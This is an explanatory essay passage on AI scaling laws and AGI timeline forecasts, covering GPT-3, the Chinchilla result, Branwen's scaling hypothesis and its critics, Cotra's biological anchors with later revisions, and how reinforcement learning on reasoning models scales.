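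GPT-3 could also write convincingly. Brown and colleagues showed people short news articles and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers were right 52% of the time for GPT-3's articles, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86% of the time for articles by a deliberately bad model.

A bug in the program meant to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data left some of them in, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. Brown and colleagues rescored each test without the suspect questions and found that most results barely changed.

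"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, said that enlarging models that only predict text was "likely to hit limits", partly because such models have no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 had particular trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. The paper suggested adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning.

### What the loss formula predicts

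Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for models of many sizes. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the formula fitted to these results, with C in petaflop/s-days:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (C), for which the formula 2.57 × C^(−0.048) gives a loss of about 1.73. The earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues, fitted to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, gives 1.76. The two groups tested their models on different text, so the losses are only roughly comparable, but the match is very good for a forecast so far beyond the original data.

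Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, which is a fall of about 10%. The last column below converts the loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-3's | 2.42 | 9% |
| GPT-3's | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times GPT-3's | 1.55 | 21% |
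| 100 times GPT-3's | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's | 1.24 | 29% |

Training runs passed a thousand times GPT-3's compute within about five years, with models such as Grok 4.

The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but not what the model will be able to do. Between the two largest models that Brown and colleagues trained, the loss fell smoothly while accuracy on two-digit addition rose from half to 100 percent, and nobody could have predicted that change from the curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this, comparing the loss to economic growth, which is smooth but doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

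Forecasters now had a measure, the loss, that was as predictable as Muehlhauser had wanted in 2013, but nobody knew what level of loss, if any, corresponded to AGI.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022 DeepMind found that laboratories had been dividing their compute badly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For a range of fixed compute budgets, they looked for the combination of size and data that gave the lowest loss. They did this in three ways, and all three showed that size and data should grow at about the same rate:

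| Source | Growth in parameters for 10 times the compute | Growth in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 3 times | about 3 times |

They gave two reasons for the difference. The first was that training changes a network's parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for every run. They measured the results of short training partway through these runs, which made it look worse than it would have with its own schedule. The second was that many of their models were very small, and the best balance between model size and data shifts slightly as models grow.

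Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Score on an exam covering 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's score also surprised forecasters. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best score on this exam would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat both predictions in March 2022.

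By the new rule, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The rule gives the best result for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so laboratories have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule recommends.

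Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a new formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unavoidable part of the loss, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from its limited training data. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so a lack of data raised its loss far more than a lack of parameters did. The total is 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

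The constant term changes the long-range forecast. If Chinchilla were given a thousand times more compute, divided evenly between model size and data, the new formula predicts that its loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.78, a drop of 8%. The GPT-3 formula, which has no constant term, predicts a drop of 28%. Under the new formula, however, the part of the loss above the constant falls by almost two-thirds, from 0.25 to 0.09. How large the improvement looks therefore depends on whether it is measured from zero or from the constant. The constant is itself an estimate, since none of the models came close to reaching it.

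### Branwen's argument

Branwen's 2020 essay turned GPT-3's results into a case for the strong scaling hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that predicts text as well as a person does must understand what the text is about.
2. Larger models keep predicting better, and gain abilities that nobody designed.
3. The curves have not bent, so still larger models should continue to improve.
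4. Much larger models would be cheap by the standards of big public projects.
5. It is therefore possible, and affordable, to find out whether scale alone leads to general intelligence.

The first step depends on what is left to learn after a model has learned the easy patterns. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information per character of text. A bit is another unit of loss, equal to about 0.69 of the units used above. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Later improvements are much smaller. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", a reader notices the wrong pronoun at once, but always getting such pronouns right lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

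Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and the best models more than 0.4 bits behind. On this account, closing the gap would require most of what people call intelligence, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or following an argument to its conclusion. A model could not close it by memorising, because the internet contains too many different sums. At some point, learning how to add takes less of the network's capacity than memorising the answers.

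Branwen had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised when they did not. Brown and colleagues were slightly more cautious about their own results and noted that "a slight bending of the curve can perhaps be detected".

Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and joked that researchers were worried about projects costing more than a ten-thousandth of the Manhattan Project. A model 100 times larger would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project, which Branwen thought a small price for a chance at human-like performance in many fields.

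Branwen also acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. Branwen had never found the first step convincing on its own, because it "feels too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and predicting text might have been another. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it showed large gains at a price a company could pay. But Branwen knew of nobody who had made a numerical forecast that those gains would appear at that model size, or who could say what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do.

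The essay wrongly says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, while the second is in nats, the natural-logarithm units used by Kaplan and colleagues. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. The mistake weakens Branwen's own case by making the next improvement look much smaller than the last. According to the GPT-3 formula, another thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by 28%, slightly more than the reduction from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

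### "Larger language models may disappoint you"

The most detailed reply was *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), by a blogger who had used every new model since the smallest GPT-2. nost accepted that the loss would keep falling, perhaps to its minimum, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but disputed that models would become smarter *fast enough to matter*. The scaling laws are important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one order of magnitude more compute, but not if it takes a hundred orders of magnitude.

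The only evidence on this point was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and the blogger nostalgebraist thought people had measured the difference badly. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller but had been trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than these tests showed, or the enormous increase in size had improved it very little.

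GPT-3 cannot have learned French from the few dozen example sentences in a prompt, so it must have learned French during training. Another blogger, janus, found that without examples it often didn't attempt a translation, and might repeat the French instead. It apparently used the examples to identify the task. A larger model may therefore score higher because it is better at identifying what the tester wants it to do, and not only because it is better at the task.

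This explanation works well for translation but less well for the word puzzles. Brown and colleagues doubted that GPT-3 had seen in training many words with random symbols between the letters, yet its score on them rose from 8% to 67% when the prompt included examples. GPT-3 was probably learning something new there, though the task was much narrower than those in most jobs.

After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost also thought that larger models made the same senseless mistakes as small ones, only less often. In one GPT-3 sample, the wizard Dumbledore dies and turns up alive in hospital, and then the text becomes a cheerful film review. Training rewards a model for improving a little at everything, so nost expected abilities to grow gradually.

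By the time nost published the essay in November 2021, it had several corrections, and nost no longer agreed with all of it. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

The objection to the argument is still a good one, because the scaling laws don't indicate how many orders of magnitude separate a given model from AGI, and the single comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was weak evidence. But the essay also predicted that larger models would remain poor at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it", and by 2026 AI was producing publishable mathematics. Laboratories had added reinforcement learning by then, so this doesn't prove that larger text predictors would have been enough.

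### How opinion changed

GPT-3 did not persuade researchers immediately. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Branwen recalled that people first ignored the GPT-3 paper or scoffed at it as a waste of computing power. Interest grew after OpenAI let some of the public try the model in the summer of 2020.

By early 2021 GPT-3 had reached a wider audience. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, said that the increase in scale "leads to surprising behavior". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a meeting at which researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One compared the work to experiments with particle accelerators, as Sutskever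 had in 2017.

In October 2020 Branwen complained that no other laboratory had come near GPT-3's size. By May 2022 several organisations had built similar models, and Google and DeepMind were prioritising scale. Branwen still called scaling "a minority paradigm", and thought that most deep-learning researchers were uninterested in it or hostile to it. This is one enthusiast's impression, but it fits the surveys of researchers, in which the median predicted date for human-level AI was still decades away.

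Branwen also predicted in 2022 that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and its competitors soon followed. Branwen later called this prediction the most important of the essay's wrong ones.

### One researcher's change of mind

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, is unusual because he wrote down both his forecasts and his reasons. He published a forecast in August 2020 and revised it in 2024. By AGI he meant a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, which he put at 95% or more. He also estimated how much of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and how much from better algorithms, and in 2020 he recalled what he would have said in 2015:

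| | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progress from compute | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Share from better algorithms | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 10% chance of AGI by | – | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | – | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% chance by | – | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2015 Irpan believed that existing models lacked several things, and he doubted that more compute would supply them. By 2020 he suspected that many human-like ways of learning might emerge in larger models. This was the main reason he gave for expecting AGI sooner, though he did not think the scaling hypothesis had been confirmed.

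Two later developments persuaded him further. In 2020 he had thought it would be very hard to make a text predictor act as if it had intentions, but some extra training on examples of instructions and good responses turned out to be enough. With this training, a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size followed instructions better than the original GPT-3.

The other development was commercial. In 2020, the most plausible route to early AGI he could imagine was that someone would build a useful product on a large language model and use the revenue to fund larger models. He judged this unlikely because so many things had to go right. By 2024, ChatGPT had attracted paying users and many competitors, and investors were spending billions on hardware. The Chinchilla result hardly affected his dates because he thought it had made models much cheaper to run but only slightly more capable for the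 same compute.

As Irpan saw more evidence for scaling and came to believe in it more, he moved his 10% year seven years earlier but left his median and 90% year unchanged. This widened his 80% interval from 35 years to 42. His 90% year was about three times as far away as his 10% year in 2020, and more than ten times as far in 2024. He explained that AGI will not take long if scaling keeps working, but will take a while if it stops.

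## Estimating the date from the compute a human-level system would need, 2020 to 2026

The scaling laws of 2020 predicted how far a model's loss would fall with more compute, but nobody knew how much compute AGI would take. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to make six estimates of the computation needed to produce a mind like a person's. She then worked out when someone could afford that much computation to train a single model. Moravec had compared computers with the speed of a working brain, but Cotra also counted the far larger amount of computation needed for training.

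TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that makes the world economy grow at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She thought there was a 90% chance that the methods of 2020 were enough to build it, given suitable data and no more computation than animal brains performed over all of evolution. This is the strong scaling hypothesis with a very high limit on computation.

### The six anchors

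Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Two of her anchors multiply the computing speed of a nervous system by a length of time.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one person's brain does from birth to age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took almost a third of that. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, because existing models needed far more data than a person does and because human inventions usually cost much more to make than their natural counterparts. She then gave the lowest values less probability, since companies could already have afforded that much compute and no transformative model existed, which brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

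The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Most animals have always been tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor. With 10²¹ worms alive at a time, each doing 10,000 FLOP a second for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from a neural network that does as much work as a brain. Cotra assumed that such a network would be about ten times less efficient than a brain, and would therefore need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience. Networks of that size usually have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her formula for training it is:

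training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the compute per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. The last two terms together give the number of training examples, which Cotra extrapolated from existing networks. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company.

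With a horizon of 8.8 hours (about 32,000 seconds), the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this case was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, or how long each training trial would need to be. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution improved that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need equally long trials. But human raters can judge a model's work quickly, and many long tasks break down into short steps of reasoning. She therefore considered short, medium and long horizons.

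The genome anchor also assumes long trials, but for a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
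| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements. Cotra said, for example, that someone could reasonably give the last row 25% instead of 10%.

### From required compute to a year

Cotra then had to estimate when anyone could afford these amounts. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the trends she used:

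- Better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, with required compute halving every 2.5 years:

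| Year | Spending on one training run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

Affordable compute overtakes required compute in 2044. The same calculation gives about 2027 for the lifetime anchor and 2070 for the evolution anchor. It leaves out the full model's limits on algorithmic progress, so its dates tend to be earlier than the full model's.

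The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reached 10% in 2031, and the median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

In Cotra's forecast, the 90% year was more than seven times as far away as the 10% year. For the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the ratio had been about five. Cotra had a detailed model and believed in scaling much more than those researchers apparently did, yet her forecast was no narrower than theirs. One reason is that her anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years to cover while spending is still rising, and about four years after spending reaches its limit. Cotra also assumed that if the evolution anchor was too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century, which by itself keeps the 90% year from falling before 2100.

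### An estimate without the compute assumption

In 2021 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated the date of AGI with almost no information about how AI works. He treated AI research as a series of attempts that began in 1956 and had so far failed. His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something that has never happened will happen on the next try. In its simplest form, counting each year as one attempt, his version is:

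chance of AGI within n years = n ÷ (n + m + k)

Here m is the number of years of failure so far, and k reflects how hard the problem seemed at the start. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, k is 299. In 2020, after 64 years of failure, the formula gives a 4% chance of success by 2036 and an 18% chance by 2100. The chance doesn't reach 50% until 2383, 363 years after 2020.

Davidson also measured attempts by research and computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, which makes success soon more likely. His central estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

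Cotra's figures were 15% by 2036 and 78% by 2100. Her milestone was slightly different from Davidson's, but most of the gap between their figures comes from her assumption that some affordable amount of compute is enough, which roughly doubles the chance by 2036 and quadruples it by 2100. In Davidson's formula, each year of failure makes success in the following year a little less likely, and there is no date by which success must come. Cotra's model sets a fixed amount of compute as the target, and exponential growth eventually reaches it.

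### The revision of 2022

Two years later, Cotra expected transformative AI about ten years sooner. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was a change in what she thought the system would need to do, which had little to do with new evidence. She had pictured a system that could do nearly all the work of a scientist, but she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly develop the rest. This is a smaller job, and programming has short horizons and plenty of training data. The change also made human-like efficiency at learning new skills less important, so she considered the short-horizon anchor more likely. She added the possibility that training might take only as much compute as enlarging a language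 model to about the size of a brain.

Cotra also changed her forecast because deep learning had not stalled and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She expected profitable products to attract more money for research. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this takes about three years off the example path.

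The Chinchilla result moved the estimated date later, because it showed that a model of a given size should train on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the brain-sized network in the example needs about nine times as much data as before, which nearly cancels the effect of correcting the prices. The date moves later only because Cotra's model uses the brain to fix the size of the network. Some readers found this odd, since a discovery that lets laboratories get more from the same compute ought to bring AGI closer. If a smaller network trained on more data can do the same work, the date should move earlier.

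Cotra wrote that her forecast had also become more concentrated. In her 2020 forecast, the probability rose from 10% to 60% between about 2032 and 2064. In her 2022 forecast, it did so between 2026 and 2050, which shortened the range from 32 years to 24. But her uncertainty had grown relative to how far away the dates were. The end of the range was less than four times as far away as the start in 2020, and seven times as far away in 2022.

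She called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and described social pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constantly that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

### Whether a brain can tell anyone what an AI needs

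In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in an essay called "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI became possible once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing their computation was no more informative. The compute AGI requires depends on which algorithms people know, and a new approach could reduce it by an amount that nobody could predict from efficiency trends.

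The method also had a poor record. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and later moved the date to 2040, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. Yudkowsky expected people to keep publishing estimates that AGI was about 30 years away until shortly before it arrived. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Yudkowsky had taken a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

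Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had not assumed an AI must use as much compute as a brain, and that her range of 13 orders of magnitude allowed for large differences between the two. Alexander also describes an argument from the report that its date does not keep receding, because her method would have given about 2050 in earlier years too, though that date could still be wrong.

In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the method as useful for setting limits on the date. If training one enormous network with known methods would work by some year, then AI will probably arrive by that year even if nobody finds anything better. This makes sense as an argument against people who expect AGI to take centuries, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument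 that AGI would come sooner. An upper limit of around 2050 is compatible with his view, and the brain provides no firm lower limit if a different design could need far less compute.

### The error in algorithmic progress

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He now thought that a median in the 2050s was about 20 years too late, but that most of the premises had held up. AI had improved largely because of compute, and spending had grown about as Cotra expected. Her inputs implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The close match was partly luck, because she had underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy.

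Alexander attributed the late date mainly to Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better methods made compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI later estimated three times. She had relied on a single study of image classifiers, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. Later research suggested that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

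The effect on the example calculation is large. This table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 2020 onwards:

| Anchor | Year with required compute halving every 2.5 years | Year with a threefold improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2037 |
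| Evolution | 2070 | 2041 |

The medium-horizon date moves 12 years earlier. If compute also grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025, as in the figures Alexander quotes, the date becomes 2030. A single training run would then cost about $200 billion.

The gap between the dates from the short-horizon and evolution anchors also shrinks from 35 years to 13, although nobody has learned anything new about which anchor is right.

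Cotra's adjustment to the published 16-month halving time accounts for less than half of the 12-year error. Without it, the medium-horizon date would have been 2039. The rest came from the study itself, and few other measurements existed in 2020.

The correction also complicates the idea that compute determines the date. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, then nearly half of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from better algorithms. A forecaster who believes in scaling still has to predict how fast algorithms will improve. The threefold figure is also an uncertain guide to AGI, because researchers can only measure progress on things that existing models already do.

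Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, had criticised the report for using single values for inputs such as the speed of algorithmic progress, which he thought made the forecast overconfident. The forecast covered a wide range of dates, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Alexander's estimate of the current median. Using other people's inputs could also make the forecast worse. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected much slower growth in spending than Cotra did. A reader commented there that their inputs would move her median from about 2050 to about 2090. But GPT-4 had already cost more in 2022 than the participants expected any training run to cost in 2024.

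### Whether the required compute was the larger mistake

Some critics thought Alexander had been too lenient with the report. They argued that extending trends in price and spending is fairly easy, but that Cotra had badly misjudged the hard part, which is estimating how much compute AGI needs. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is a reasonable estimate of the same thing, and they saw no reason to think that the computation done by worms is relevant to AI. The economist David Roodman had raised a related concern before the report came out. His main criticism, recorded in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of the report's "ecumenical" approach.

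Alexander had already argued in the retrospective that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This shows that the extreme anchors had little effect on the median, but not that the middle anchor is right.

An update of a later model helps to separate the two errors. In 2023 Davidson published a model of how AI might automate the economy, which took its compute requirement from Cotra's approach and predicted full automation in about 2040. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, corrected the growth rates and also reduced the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP:

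| Change to Davidson's model | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower required compute | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander cites this work for the claim that corrected growth rates bring the date to about 2030, but leaves out the second change, which alone moved the date further than the first did. Required compute matters almost as much in the example path above. Cutting it 5,000-fold, as Crox did, moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2034 without any change to algorithmic progress.

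Crox based the lower requirement on what AI systems could already do rather than on biology. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. This approach has the advantage of starting from systems people can test. But Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data, and the six orders of magnitude rest partly on comparisons between animals' brains.

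One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had decided Cotra's date from the start. The commenter suggested that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. Alexander disagreed, because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter replied that in 2022 she had found several other ways to shorten her forecast. Such adjustments were possible, since the choice of anchor alone can move the model's date by more than 40 years, but that flexibility also makes the suspicion very hard to test.

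Nobody has built transformative AI by Cotra's definition, so her compute requirement cannot yet be called wrong, but her anchors are becoming testable. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. At the growth rates Alexander quotes, training runs would reach the short-horizon median in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2030.

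## Whether scale alone explains progress since 2022

Cotra's forecast depended on when someone could afford a single large enough training run. Training runs grew enormously after 2022, but laboratories also changed how they used computing power. Amodei, whom Ord quotes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, dates the change to 2024. Until then, laboratories had mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then also began to scale reinforcement learning, which rewards models for reasoning their way to the right answer. Those models also use much more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer each question.

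The history so far fits the strong scaling hypothesis if all three count as scale, and the weak version if reinforcement learning on a language model counts as a new idea.

### Pretraining and the supply of text

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, according to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, a model one more such step up should also be trained on about ten times as much text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the need for text grows tenfold about every three years. The supply of human writing grows much more slowly. A laboratory that had already used a tenth of all useful text would use up the rest in about three years.

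A laboratory with no new text can still build a larger network, but it gains less from doing so. The version of Llama 3 mentioned earlier has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the limited size and limited text of such a network each add about 0.08 to its loss, on top of the 1.69 that no model can avoid. Making the network infinitely large would remove only the 0.08 that comes from its size. Laboratories can also repeat text or have models write more of it, but the formula doesn't cover either method.

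Insiders disagree about how far returns have fallen. Ord wrote in November 2025 that pretraining scaling had stalled. That month, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever called the data "very clearly finite", but said Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains. Laboratories now keep confidential most of the measurements that could settle the question.

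### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning model", in September 2024. In the simplest version of the training method, as Sutskever described it, a laboratory repeats these steps:

1. It gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer.
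3. The laboratory grades the answer.
4. Training uses that one grade to adjust how likely the model is to take each of the steps that led to it.

The model learns from reasoning it generates itself, so the supply of human text no longer limits training. As in AlphaZero's self-play, the laboratory uses computing power to generate training examples, but it still needs suitable problems and a way to check the answers.

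OpenAI published charts of the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. Ord measured the slopes:

| What OpenAI increased | Increase | Change in AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% |

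The last row comes from a different version of the test. In both versions, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by about 16 percentage points, compared with 30 for a tenfold increase in inference. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference therefore takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model learns so little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds one time in a hundred. A model with GPT-3's loss fails to predict about 25,000 bits in a text of 10,000 tokens, and it can learn from all of them. Many of those bits reflect trivial choices, such as which synonym an author used, while the grade measures exactly what the laboratory wants to improve. Still, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides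 less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

Scaling up reinforcement learning at first improved models for little extra compute, because laboratories had been using so little of it. The earliest reasoning models probably took only about 1% more compute to train than the ordinary models they were built on. In an example from Ord, a laboratory increases its reinforcement learning tenfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%. Total training compute rises by only 9%, and the model improves about as much as it would if it reasoned three times as long about every question.

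The bargain ends once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had reached that point. This is what further increases would cost if pretraining stayed the same size:

| Further increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute | Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year |
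|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 1 year |
| 100 times | about 50 times | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 times | about 5,000 times | 5.3 years |
| 1 million times | about 500,000 times | 8.2 years |

Ord thinks that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take the millionfold increase in the last row. Other researchers had found that 100 times more training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, that 1,000 becomes 1,000,000. Ord calculates that this increase would mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres, and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

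The estimate is extremely sensitive to the exponent. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 32,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that Ord had very little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Public research on how reinforcement learning improves with compute had barely begun. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blog post about the first systematic attempt to measure this, criticizes the field for constantly talking about scaling but hardly studying it.

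### Thinking for longer

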